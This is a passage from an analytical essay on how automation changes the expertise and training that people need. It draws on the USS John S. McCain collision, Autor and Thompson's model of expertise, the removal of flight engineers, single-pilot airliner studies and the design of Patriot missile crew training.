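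Like the airlines' practice of leaving pilots to learn the harder autopilot modes on ordinary flights, this approach was weak because it depended on busy people having time to teach. In 2010, a review led by the retired vice admiral Phillip Balisle criticised the reliance on computer-based training and the cuts to ships' crews that had left fewer people to teach. By 2012 the Navy had restored a classroom course of about eight weeks.

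On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was approaching the Singapore Strait before dawn. Its crew steered with touch screens that sent commands through a computer to the rudders and engines. The system made few decisions itself, so it was supervisory control only in Sheridan and Hennessy's broad sense. But the crew could transfer control of the steering and of each propeller separately between stations on the bridge, and they had to know which station controlled what.

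The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once, and ordered another sailor to take over the speed. While moving the throttles to the second sailor's station, the crew unintentionally moved the steering there too. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although it was working at the station next to him. The crew then tried to slow down, but they had not linked the throttles, so at first only one propeller slowed and the ship turned left, across the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. By the time they worked out where the steering was, it was too late to avoid a collision. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

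The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge operating procedures. Several people on watch were on temporary assignment from the cruiser USS *Antietam*, which had a different steering system, and they had not properly learned the destroyer's. The Navy's own investigation found that even the person responsible for training standards on the steering system did not fully understand how to transfer control between stations.

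Other causes had little to do with training. The crew were using a backup mode that let one station take over steering without the other's agreement, and the NTSB found that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely. The bridge team had averaged less than five hours of sleep in the previous day. The captain had also decided to wait until later that morning to call up the larger, more experienced team the ship normally used in crowded waters.

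Better training alone would more plausibly have prevented the harm in this case than in the other two. No equipment had failed, and no instrument gave a false reading. A crew that had practised responding to a loss of steering on that system would have checked which station had control, and the actual crew had about three minutes to do so.

The 2003 cut is much less clearly to blame. The Navy had abandoned the discs years before the collision, and the course the discs had replaced was for officers, while enlisted sailors were operating the helm and throttles. The crew lacked practice on one particular system, which a general course ashore might never have covered. The cut may still have contributed indirectly, because by 2017 officers who had learned from the discs were senior enough to be teaching others, but the collision alone isn't enough to establish that.

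Another destroyer, USS *Fitzgerald*, had collided with a container ship two months earlier, killing seven sailors. After the two accidents, the Navy gave new officers more classroom and simulator time, made them log their hours on watch, and introduced assessments they had to pass as their careers progressed. In 2019 it also announced that it would replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, which crews preferred.

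Early in 2018, the Navy tested 164 junior officers who had already qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. According to a 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examiners had no concerns about 27 of them, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. The captains who had certified these officers evidently did not apply a reliable standard. But nobody had given the same test to officers who trained before 2003, so the results cannot show whether the classroom course had produced better officers. The auditors found that the Navy risked repeating this omission, because it had lengthened its training without adequate plans to measure whether officers became better at handling ships.

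## When automation does reduce the expertise needed

Unlike the missile crews, the airline pilots and the destroyer's helmsman, most people who work with an automated system don't have to act when it goes wrong. If a warehouse's stock computer breaks down, for example, the clerk waits for somebody to repair it. The best evidence that automation can reduce the expertise a job needs comes from ordinary work like this.

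### Two kinds of clerk

Before computers were cheap, American accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, drew up inventories and computed prices. Computers could take over much of both jobs, but Autor and Thompson (2025) show in *Expertise* that the two groups went in opposite directions.

| | 1980 | 2018 |
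|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Their average hourly wage, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Their average hourly wage, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks remained after computers took over the others. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do. Accounting work then paid more because fewer people could do it, while inventory work paid less because many more people could.

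### How the model works

Their model ranks tasks by the expertise they require, on a scale from 0 to 1. Generic tasks, such as greeting customers, need no training and rank below zero. A worker with expertise of 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it.

A job is a bundle of tasks, running from generic ones up to the hardest, which the model calls φ. Workers cannot share out the bundle among themselves. Each of them must be able to do every task in it that a machine does not do. Automation begins with the easiest of the expert tasks and works upwards, and I marks how far it has got. While I is below φ, machines do this share of the job's tasks:

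I / (φ + θ(1 − φ))

Here θ sets how much generic work jobs contain. Autor and Thompson set it to 1.5 in their illustrations. If the hardest task in a job is at 0.6, machines do 25 per cent of the job when automation reaches 0.3, and about 42 per cent when it reaches 0.5. Each worker produces more with the machines' help, so the wage rises. But she still needs expertise of 0.6, because she still does the hardest task.

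When automation reaches 0.6, a machine takes over that task too. Anyone can now do the job, so newcomers enter it and the wage suddenly drops to the level of other unskilled work. The same technology can therefore make a worker better off for years before it makes her expertise worthless.

The model depends on some convenient assumptions, including that when a job's output becomes cheaper, customers buy enough more of it to keep the workers' pay from falling. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation for the accounting figures, which is that employers needed fewer clerks simply because each one did more work.

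The model and the data also measure a job's expertise differently. In the model, the hardest task determines who can do the job, while in the data Autor and Thompson measure the average expertise of its tasks. If a computer takes over the simple tasks, the average rises but the hardest task stays the same. Without having to learn anything new, an accounting clerk may spend all day on problems that used to fill only her afternoons. It is safer to say that automating simple tasks concentrates the expertise in a job than to say that it always lengthens the training.

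### What happened in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the words in official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, rather than judging each job themselves. They counted a word as a sign of expertise if it was rare and used mostly in one field, as "elasticity" is in economics. Because rarity alone would make "mop" look like a specialist's term, they corrected the scores with a list of words familiar to American fourth-graders.

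The measure is still crude. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, and managers score low because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". But it predicts pay. Jobs one standard deviation higher on the scale paid about 18 per cent more in 1980 and 36 per cent more in 2018, and a clear difference remained after the researchers allowed for education.

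They then used a language model to match tasks by meaning across the two years and identify which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. File clerks lost tasks such as operating a keypunch, which raised the average expertise of their work by 0.23 on this scale. They gained tasks such as entering data into a computer, which lowered it by 0.28. Overall, their work came to need slightly less expertise, though an employer who looked only at the lost tasks would have concluded that it needed more.

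Across 303 occupations, wages tended to fall and employment to rise where expert tasks had disappeared, and the opposite happened where simple tasks had disappeared. The number of tasks had a separate effect, since occupations that gained tasks also gained workers. Autor and Thompson also calculated how the expertise each job required would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it contained in 1977. The calculated changes predicted later changes in wages, which makes it less likely that wages were driving the changes in the work.

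This is good evidence that automation has opened some jobs to people with less expertise, but the study did not measure the length of training courses. Employers who save on expertise also should not assume they will need fewer workers. The inventory clerk's job became easier to enter, but the number of inventory clerks in the country nearly tripled.

For anyone who supervises a machine, the model's most important assumption is that nobody needs a skill once a machine can do the task. This is roughly true of adding up a ledger, but not of flying an aircraft by hand, because an autopilot can fly for hours and then return control to the pilot without warning.

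### The flight engineer's seat

Aviation has one clear case in which automation removed an expert from the workplace. Many early jet airliners carried a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure while two pilots flew. Smaller jets had flown with two-person crews since the mid-1960s. In August 1980, the FAA approved a new smaller jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two, and Boeing and Airbus were planning larger aircraft for two-person crews.

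The pilots' union ALPA objected. After an agreement with the union averted a walkout, President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the matter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its three members, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), published their findings as *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*.

Boeing planned to eliminate the need for a flight engineer on its 757 and 767 by simplifying the aircraft's systems and automating their operation and monitoring. ALPA replied that much of the engineer's work would move to the pilots, who would not always have the information in view and would need more steps for some tasks. It also wanted a third crew member to look out for other aircraft.

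McLucas and colleagues tested these claims against 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
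| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large gap in the top row is misleading because it came mostly from the Boeing 747, which had a crew of three and many turbulence injuries that a smaller crew would not have prevented. None of the other differences was statistically significant, and the last one favours three-person crews. The task force concluded that the two safety records were indistinguishable and rejected Boeing's claim that the company's own figures proved two-person crews superior.

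Some evidence did favour the union. The third crew member was the first to see the other aircraft in 37 per cent of the near collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to avoid. Two-person crews also appeared to report straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. But these reports were voluntary and unverified, and a crew that reports more mistakes does not necessarily make more.

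The 74 crew-related accidents were too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The task force also mostly compared aircraft designed for a crew of two with aircraft designed for a crew of three, so its results do not show that an airline could safely have taken the engineer out of an older jet and left the panel unattended.

Still, the predicted decline in safety did not occur in any way the task force could measure. ALPA had fought for the third seat, but *Aviation's Safeguard*, its later argument for keeping two pilots in every airliner, describes the two-person crew as rigorously tested and proven safe.

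The case therefore supports the claim that automation can reduce the number of experts needed, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the remaining experts need less training. The task force recommended that co-pilots hold a full airline transport licence and a qualification for the particular aircraft, and it called for more research on training for the new cockpits. The flight engineer's job disappeared partly because two qualified pilots remained to handle whatever the automation could not.

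### Safer aircraft and the pilots who fly them

A broader argument for the claim is that more automated aircraft crash less often, so their pilots may need less expertise. In the task force's data, both the total accident rate and the crew-related rate fell sharply during the 1970s, although the fatal accident rate stayed roughly level, at less than one per million departures. For later decades, Airbus publishes statistics that group airliners into generations by technology, and each generation has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before.

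Comparing generations of technology can mislead when one has been in service longer than the other. ALPA had once used reports from the mid-1970s to try to show that newer technology failed more often. In 1976, one newer engine had twice the shutdown rate of an older one, but it was in its third full year of service and the older engine was in its thirteenth. When the task force compared the two engines at the same age, the newer one did better in seven of its first eight years.

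The same caution applies to accident figures that favor newer aircraft. Newer aircraft also have better engines and terrain warnings, and their pilots have trained in better simulators. Airbus, which sells the latest generation, also has an interest in the comparison. Accidents have fallen, and automation is very probably part of the reason. But the figures come from aircraft flown by highly trained crews, so they cannot show how safe the same aircraft would be with crews who knew less.

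Light aircraft are a harder test because they often have only one pilot, who may fly just for pleasure. In 2010, the NTSB compared light aircraft that had conventional dials with similar ones that had "glass cockpits", in which screens replace the dials. The aircraft with screens had a lower overall accident rate but a higher fatal accident rate. Their owners tended to use them for longer trips and to rely on instruments more often, so the screens may not have caused the higher fatal rate. Even so, the better equipment had not clearly improved safety, and the NTSB called for training specific to glass cockpits.

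AVweb describes a more recent warning, a November safety briefing from the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee on accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. Private and other non-airline flying in the United States has about 40 of these accidents in a typical year, and roughly half are fatal. But the committee credited technology that improves pilots' awareness of their surroundings with helping to reduce their number. A moving map that shows high ground, for example, spares the pilot difficult mental work.

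But the committee named automation as a contributing factor in some of the accidents. An autopilot can hold an altitude while ice builds up on the wings or fuel drains unevenly, so the pilot may not feel that anything is wrong until the autopilot can no longer compensate. Some autopilots in light aircraft cannot account for terrain and will hold a heading towards a hillside. The committee advised pilots to learn the limits of their systems, know how to disconnect them quickly and practise flying by hand.

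AVweb gives no figure for how many of the accidents involved automation, so we cannot weigh the harm against the benefit. Many of the accidents had other causes. In a sample of 41 accidents, 11 pilots had continued flying by sight into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 accidents were fatal. Six of those pilots were qualified to fly on instruments, so a lack of formal training does not explain their deaths.

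The two findings are compatible. A map that warns of high ground can prevent accidents among pilots of all skill levels without reducing what a pilot needs to know when the autopilot fails in cloud.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed going further than the task force did. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that some can rest. Under the manufacturers' plan, these flights could carry only two pilots, and one could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone with the help of automation. A later step could be a single pilot for the whole flight.

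The European aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the study's results from earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. According to EASA, one experiment took place in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024.

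In the experiments, the resting pilot was away from the controls for up to two and a half hours. The study compared that period with ordinary flying, scenario by scenario. The autopilot could do most of the work of cruising, but nobody had found a good replacement for the other things a second pilot does.

One of a pilot's tasks is noticing when a colleague is ill. In an older simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect subtle incapacitation in the pilot beside them. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation, and devices that measure brain activity or heart rhythm are probably too intrusive for pilots to accept. A system that monitors for unusual commands would be of little use during cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods.

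A second pilot also checks decisions. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers had no technical substitute for this kind of conversation.

The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup at first, because people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking and some emergencies allow far less time. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time. Even without an emergency, a half-awake pilot could be left in charge if the pilot on duty urgently needed the toilet.

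The results were better for the proposal when crews faced an engine fire. Crews whose rest had been interrupted handled it as well as the others did. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test was easier than one in which the fire wakes the pilot.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that the plan is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not assess how well those systems would work. The conclusion is still a serious obstacle, because a regulator that requires equal safety needs evidence of it.

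The proposal would not have reduced training either. As with the flight engineer, employing fewer experts would have meant requiring more of each one. The researchers expected pilots to need additional instruction in flying alone, briefing a colleague who has just woken up and handling emergencies during the handover. They thought this would add little to existing training costs, and that using a single pilot for the whole flight would require even more training.

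AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the regulator wanted more research and new technology before it would recommend going ahead. EASA has since focused its rulemaking on "smart cockpit" equipment, such as alertness monitoring, for cockpits that still have two pilots. It says it would consider smaller crews only after the equipment had proved effective in those cockpits. This order is sensible because airlines can learn how often the equipment misses a sick or drowsy pilot while a second pilot is there to notice.

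### Taxis without drivers

In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson says that taxi drivers relied on detailed knowledge of local streets until satellite navigation automated it. He says wages then fell and many more people became drivers. He offered this as an illustration, not a result of the study, but it fits the model well. A driver whose navigation fails can pull over and look at a map, so he doesn't need to have memorised the city.

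Nobody riding in a driverless taxi, such as one of Waymo's, needs to know how to drive, because passengers have no part in the driving. If the car cannot determine how to proceed, staff elsewhere can give it guidance, or it can stop until help arrives. The driver of a Tesla on Autopilot still needs to know how to drive, because he may have to take the wheel.

How much the remote staff need to know depends on what the company asks them to do. Telling a stationary car which lane is open is fairly simple. Steering a moving car through traffic over a delayed video link could be harder than driving it from inside. The company also needs engineers and mechanics, so some of the expertise is still needed outside the car.

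This arrangement is possible because a taxi can usually stop within seconds. A stationary car may block a street or leave its passenger in an awkward place, but an airliner that slows too much can stall, and one over the Atlantic has to keep flying until a pilot or an automatic system lands it. The arrangement is weakest when many taxis need help at once. If a power cut put out a city's traffic lights, a remote team large enough for an ordinary evening might be much too small.

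### When the person is no longer the fallback

These cases suggest that a person can need less expertise when they no longer have to take over from the machine, or when taking over is easy. A passenger in a driverless taxi never has to take over, and a taxi driver with a paper map can do so easily. The two pilots of an airliner may still have to take over, and doing so is not easy. Autor and Thompson's model can accommodate the pilots if it is changed so that a task leaves the job only when the worker will never have to take it back, rather than as soon as a machine can do it.

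For a job to need less expertise, workers must seldom have to take over from failed automation, and the automation must also remove the tasks that made the job difficult. Accounting clerks seldom have to take over from a failed computer, but their work became more expert because the computer took over the easy tasks. Both conditions held for inventory clerks.

The reduction in expertise also has to hold for everyone involved. Crews no longer needed a separate person with a flight engineer's knowledge, but the pilots took on some of the engineer's duties.

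The hardest part to judge in advance is whether people can easily take over when the automation fails. Pilots of the 737 MAX could easily switch off the motors that MCAS used, but they had difficulty recognising when to do it. An employer who wants to rely on an easy takeover should test it with ordinary staff who do not know what is about to fail. For example, a warehouse manager could switch off the stock system one morning and see whether the clerks can carry on with pencil and paper.

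An organisation could also decide to cut expertise even though taking over from the machine is difficult, because a machine that rarely fails may do less harm with a poor supervisor than the previous system did with a good one. This can be reasonable for software that approves invoices. It is much harder to defend for an airliner, and an airline that shortened its pilots' training while still relying on them as the fallback would only make the training double bind worse.

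## How training for supervisory control is designed

An organisation that keeps people as the fallback for its automation has to decide what to teach them and how to check that they have learned it. One of the most detailed answers is a 2006 report by Hawley and colleagues on training missile crews, prompted by the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Most of its method would also suit people who supervise other automated systems.

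One definition of training is practice relevant to the job, with feedback. By that definition, a simulator is a place where training can happen, not training in itself. Its designers still have to know what people need to practise and what an instructor should tell them afterwards.

### The training cycle, applied to a loss of airspeed

Hawley and colleagues adapted a cycle that Cannon-Bowers and three colleagues had published in 1998. The cycle begins with an analysis of the job, moves to a scripted exercise, and ends with a debrief.

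Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals block its airspeed probes. The readings drop and disagree, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnect, much as they did on Air France flight 447. The aircraft was flying steadily a second earlier and has hardly changed, so if the pilots keep the same pitch (the angle of the nose) and thrust, it will continue at about the same speed whatever the displays show. The exercise below is invented, including its figures, but it follows the steps of the cycle.

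Designers begin with *job and task analysis*. They work out what the crew must do, including the mental work, and break each activity down until they reach skills the trainees already have. They have to study the job as crews do it now, because merely updating a list from an older aircraft may miss what the automation has changed, such as which displays depend on the faulty probes. Hawley and colleagues cite a 2003 complaint by the Defense Science Board that the Army rarely did this step properly, an "original sin" that affected training throughout the life of most systems.

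The analysis produces a *skill inventory*, which for this emergency would include comparing the airspeed displays, remembering the normal pitch and thrust for cruise, handling the aircraft gently in thin air, recognising a stall, dividing the work between two pilots and dealing with air traffic control.

The designers then turn the skills into *learning objectives*. For example, a crew might have to keep the aircraft safely level for five minutes without a reliable airspeed reading, then say which instruments they relied on.

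Designers then write the *scripted events*. Each event prompts a particular skill, because trainees need a reason to use a skill in the scenario if they are to learn it.

| Time | What happens in the simulator | What the crew should notice | What they should decide and do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The airspeed displays drop by different amounts, and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnect | The displays disagree, but pitch, thrust and altitude have barely changed | Treat the airspeed as unreliable, keep the wings level and hold the same pitch and thrust |
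| 0:20 | The flight director reappears and commands a climb | The command may depend on the faulty readings | Ignore it and switch it off |
| 1:30 | A controller asks for a turn and a climb | The crew has not finished its checklist | Decline and report the problem |
| 4:00 | One airspeed display returns to normal | The reading fits the pitch and thrust | Compare it with other instruments before relying on it |

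The designers also need *performance measures and standards*. A measure describes behaviour clearly enough for an examiner to tell whether it happened, and a standard defines how well it must be done. For example, the measure might be that a pilot says aloud that the airspeeds disagree, and the standard that the pilot does so within 15 seconds. Other standards might require the pilot to keep the pitch within two degrees of its starting value for the first minute and the altitude within 300 feet. The crew might pass the whole exercise if the aircraft stays well clear of both a stall and its maximum speed, and if both pilots can explain their choices.

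### Why ticking off tasks is not enough

A checklist would be easier for the examiner, and it works for a job such as setting up a missile launcher, where the steps come in a fixed order and clear rules govern any branches. It works less well for supervising an air battle or an airliner in trouble, where what people do next depends on what they have just learned. Several routes can also lead to the same good result, which Hawley and colleagues call "equifinality".

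In the airspeed exercise, one crew might hold the pitch steady while the pilot monitoring compares the displays, and switch off the flight director when it reappears. Another might switch off the flight director at once, set the pitch and thrust from memory, and compare the displays afterwards. Both crews have done well, but scoring the order of their steps against a list would penalise one of them. Scoring by speed can also mislead, because a crew that holds the aircraft steady and takes 40 seconds over the diagnosis may be safer than one that gives the wrong diagnosis in five seconds.

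A crew that should fail can also pass when graded against a list. The pilots might make the right call, read the right checklist and switch off the right equipment, but keep changing the pitch in between in response to a false airspeed reading. Hawley and colleagues saw the same risk with Patriot, where a trainee could meet every task standard and still be "clueless" about how to fight the air battle.

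In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, a practical guide for the officers who run Patriot training, Hawley and Mares (2007) advise setting standards for single tasks first and then for the whole job. Trainees would meet the whole-job standard by coping with benchmark scenarios of known difficulty. The drawback is that examiners need more judgement to decide whether a trainee coped well than to tick off a list of tasks. Hawley and Mares want units to check the quality of their own evaluations.

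### Diagnosis, debrief and a different surprise

After the exercise, the instructor must find out why a performance fell short, which Hawley and colleagues call *performance diagnosis*. Suppose three crews each let the aircraft climb 1,500 feet. The first never noticed that the displays disagreed. The second noticed but followed the flight director. The third understood the situation but pulled too hard on the controls because it had never flown by hand at that height. All three would get the same score for altitude, but only the third mainly needs practice in handling the aircraft.

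The *debrief*, which the Army calls an after-action review, should come soon after the exercise and deal with particular actions. It should cover why each decision was right or wrong, because a replay only shows what happened. For example, a crew that followed the flight director needs to hear which readings the flight director may have been using, and should then fly that part again.

Hawley and colleagues estimate that a scenario is useful for about three runs with the same trainees, after which the trainees recognise it and begin to "game" it. For example, a pilot who knows that the airspeed indication is about to fail can hold the pitch without having to notice the failure or decide how to respond.

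A second scenario could therefore remove the warning signs. During a climb, ice blocks all the probes in the same way and traps air inside them. As the outside pressure falls, every display shows the same false increase in speed. The automation stays connected, and the autopilot raises the nose to slow the aircraft, so its real speed drops. The best clue is that the nose is too high for a normal climb. This scenario is closer to the hardest test that Casner and colleagues gave 747 pilots.

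In a third scenario, the airspeed readings should be correct. The aircraft is slowing down, perhaps because the engines have lost power, and a crew that has learned to distrust a falling speed will do nothing until the aircraft stalls. Without this scenario, the first two could replace one reflex with another. All three can use the same whole-job standard, since each requires the crew to keep a safe speed and explain which instruments it trusted.

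### Routine and adaptive expertise

These variations are meant to develop adaptive expertise, which is the ability to recognise and handle situations that the procedures do not cover. Routine expertise is competence in the situations they do cover. Hawley and colleagues want crews to acquire routine expertise first, because people who are still looking for the right switch have little attention left for an unfamiliar problem.

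Hawley and Mares use the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure to explain why adaptive expertise is hard to acquire. An expert recognises a pattern in a set of cues, recalls what worked before, and runs through it in her mind before acting, rather than listing options and weighing them. This is fast and usually right, but it can go wrong when a new situation shares most of its cues with an old one, as when a descending Tornado jet appears on the screen as a missile. The expert then has to notice the cue that does not fit and start thinking deliberately.

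Army practice often stopped at the earlier stage. Hawley and Mares describe one Patriot battalion's programme, which they thought well designed. It expected soldiers to master the basics within 90 days of arrival, qualify in a crew for a medium-intensity air battle within 180 days, and qualify for a high-intensity one within 270. But people in Patriot units told the researchers that the 180-day certificate was a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares call a crew at that point a novice crew, able to cope when things are what they appear to be. They warn commanders not to confuse certified crews with qualified ones. They also watched a unit prepare to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its training events without meeting the objectives for individuals and crews.

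Hawley and colleagues agree with the Defense Science Board's recommendation of unbriefed surprises, but they warn that if instructors add the two errors of 2003 to every exercise, crews will come to expect those errors as routine. They want trainees to treat each surprise as one example of a larger class, and to practise noticing that something does not fit. This is good advice, but writing a scenario about one known fault is much easier than teaching a general habit of noticing.

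Trainees also need to fail sometimes. Klein and Pierce criticised the military habit of making training gradually harder while protecting people from mistakes. Crews trained this way become good at the routine and believe they are ready for combat, a condition Klein and Pierce named "experiosclerosis".

### Practice with a coach

Hawley and colleagues attach the most importance to *deliberate practice*, in which people work on particular weaknesses under a coach who gives them continual feedback. Much of the training they saw in Patriot units was closer to free play, with crews fighting simulated air battles while no expert watched closely. If a crew shot down the right target for the wrong reason, there was nobody to point this out.

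The claim that no learning takes place without feedback goes too far if it means feedback from an instructor. A pilot who lands heavily can feel the mistake without being told. The claim is much stronger for judgements whose results stay hidden. A missile crew that accepts a doubtful classification and happens to be right will probably accept the next one more readily.

Hawley and colleagues' figure for the amount of practice needed is also uncertain. They cite the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. Other researchers they cite say 10,000, and they acknowledge that the number depends on what counts as an expert. Neither figure came from missile crews. The estimate makes it reasonable to doubt that four months on the job is enough, but an employer could not use it to set the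 length of a course. Hawley and colleagues say that people should leave training when they reach the required standard rather than after a fixed number of hours.

Good coaches are also scarce. A decade later, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings interviewed 55 trainers and leaders at the Air Defense School and in operational units for *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017). The soldiers who trained new arrivals in each battery did so on top of another job, and many had little or no preparation for teaching. One unit had given the role to a junior soldier because of staff turnover and his "knack for teaching". He may have been excellent, but Hawley and colleagues had in mind an expert with recent experience.

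The best example of coached practice that Graves and colleagues observed was an Army certification event for battalions about to go overseas. Crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes and followed by a review. The people running the simulation changed the scenarios as they went along, sometimes in response to what crews said over the radio about their plans, which made the battles hard to memorise.

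### Training people to use automation that is sometimes wrong

A supervisor who always distrusts the automation is not much use either, because checking everything takes time that a missile crew may not have. Hawley and colleagues want supervisors' trust to depend on the situation. Drawing on the researchers Lee and See, they say people should learn how reliable an imperfect system is, why it fails, and how their use of it affects its reliability.

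Trainees learn about the system's reliability first so that they know how much checking is worth doing. But an average can mislead them. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 aircraft and missiles. It is right 99 per cent of the time in 950 ordinary cases, but only 60 per cent of the time in the other 50, when friendly aircraft are descending towards the battery. Overall it is right about 97 per cent of the time, yet about 20 of its 30 mistakes occur in those 50 cases. A crew that knows only the overall figure will check too little when aircraft are descending and perhaps too much otherwise.

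Knowing why the system fails lets people recognise a risky case they have not seen before. Patriot classified objects by how they flew, so a crew that knew this could suspect that it might misclassify any friendly aircraft whose path resembled a missile's, not only a Tornado. A pilot who knows that the airspeed reading depends on a small opening in a probe can work out that ice, insects or a forgotten cover might make it false.

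People who know the situations in which an automated system fails can watch for them. Airline crews, for example, might learn that ice crystals near large storms can block the probes that measure airspeed, and agree before reaching a storm on the pitch and thrust they would hold if that happened. This takes little effort and directs extra attention to where it is most likely to help.

Training can cover a system's weaknesses only if someone has looked for them. Hawley and colleagues say that developers must test a system beyond the conditions it was built for and be "brutally honest" with its users about the results. They also cite research suggesting that automation that is right less than 75 per cent of the time is worse than none, in which case the answer is to fix or remove it rather than train people to cope with it.

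Hawley and colleagues are less sure that operators can learn to adjust their trust to each situation. Even well-prepared operators might not be able to tell in time whether to trust the automation, and the researchers asked for more work on this question. Explaining the automation's weakness to operators also does not ensure that anyone will be watching when it matters.

### Should beginners start with less automation?

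Hawley and colleagues left open whether people can learn to supervise a system by practising only on the automated version. In manual work, beginners can start with easy cases and take on harder ones as they improve. Automated systems often give beginners no easy cases to practise on, because the system does the whole job until it fails and the beginner then has to do the most difficult part.

Klein argues that clever technology can prevent people from becoming experts. A system that filters information may hide cues that a beginner must learn to connect with what happens next. The beginner gets used to waiting for the machine's answer and never learns to search for evidence. On this view, a new missile operator should spend some time using raw radar tracks to tell aircraft from missiles, and a new pilot should navigate for a while without a flight management system.

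Two findings from other fields give some support to teaching people to work by hand before they use automation. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers learned less about a new library when they had an AI assistant. In a study of 747 pilots, those who kept their handling skills for years had learned them thoroughly in older aircraft. But the trial did not test working by hand before getting the assistant, and the pilot study had no comparison group that had started with automation.

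There are good reasons to hesitate before teaching manual methods. They take time away from training for the job people will have, and some of what people learn may be useless or even harmful. Nobody can intercept a ballistic missile by working through each step by hand, so a crew that practised doing so would learn habits it could never use. The manual version may also no longer exist, in which case somebody has to build it in a simulator.

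The value of manual practice may depend on the skill. It makes most sense for tasks the supervisor would have to do after a failure, such as holding an aircraft's pitch, and for judgements needed to check the machine. It makes less sense for work that only the machine will ever do. An employer could test this by training one group on the full system throughout and another with parts of it switched off at first, for the same total hours, and then giving both groups the same unfamiliar failures to handle.

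### What Patriot crews found hardest

In a later study, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) drew eight problems from earlier research and interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier sorted the problems by how much they could harm a mission, with a score of 8 for the most harmful.

| Problem | Average score |
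|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying aircraft and missiles | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Doing two people's jobs at once | 2.8 |

The low score for automation bias is surprising because earlier crews had shot down friendly aircraft after trusting the system. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed the danger so often that they would not simply accept a recommendation to fire. That may be true, but people who accept a machine's advice without thinking are unlikely to notice that they do it. The warrant officers, who specialise in the system, worried about automation bias more than the others did. The groups were too small for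 Drzymala and colleagues to test this difference, and the scores measure soldiers' beliefs rather than their performance.

Drzymala and colleagues think automation bias often starts with ignorance. An operator who does not know that a particular fault makes the system worse at identifying aircraft has no reason to question what it displays. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests teaching people why the system behaves as it does as well as which settings to change. Soldiers said they had acquired much of that knowledge on their own, particularly on deployments. But if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that the bias also comes from lapses of attention, better knowledge will remove only part of it.

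The researchers identified six main skills: managing the crew's work together, making decisions, interpreting data, keeping track of the situation, operating the system and staying vigilant. They proposed seven changes, including scoring these skills directly, because most evaluations recorded only whether the crew hit the missile and spared the friendly aircraft, which a crew can do by luck. They also wanted crews to learn each other's jobs before deployment, study how the rest of the command chain works, and spend time away from the console talking through the later consequences of an action.

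Vigilance was difficult to train. Patriot operators on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, mostly watching, but in training they fight short battles full of targets. The exercises therefore leave out the long uneventful stretches in which complacency develops, and it is hard to see how a busy unit could include them. An instructor could hide one false classification in an uneventful six-hour shift, but that would take up most of a day's training.

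### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

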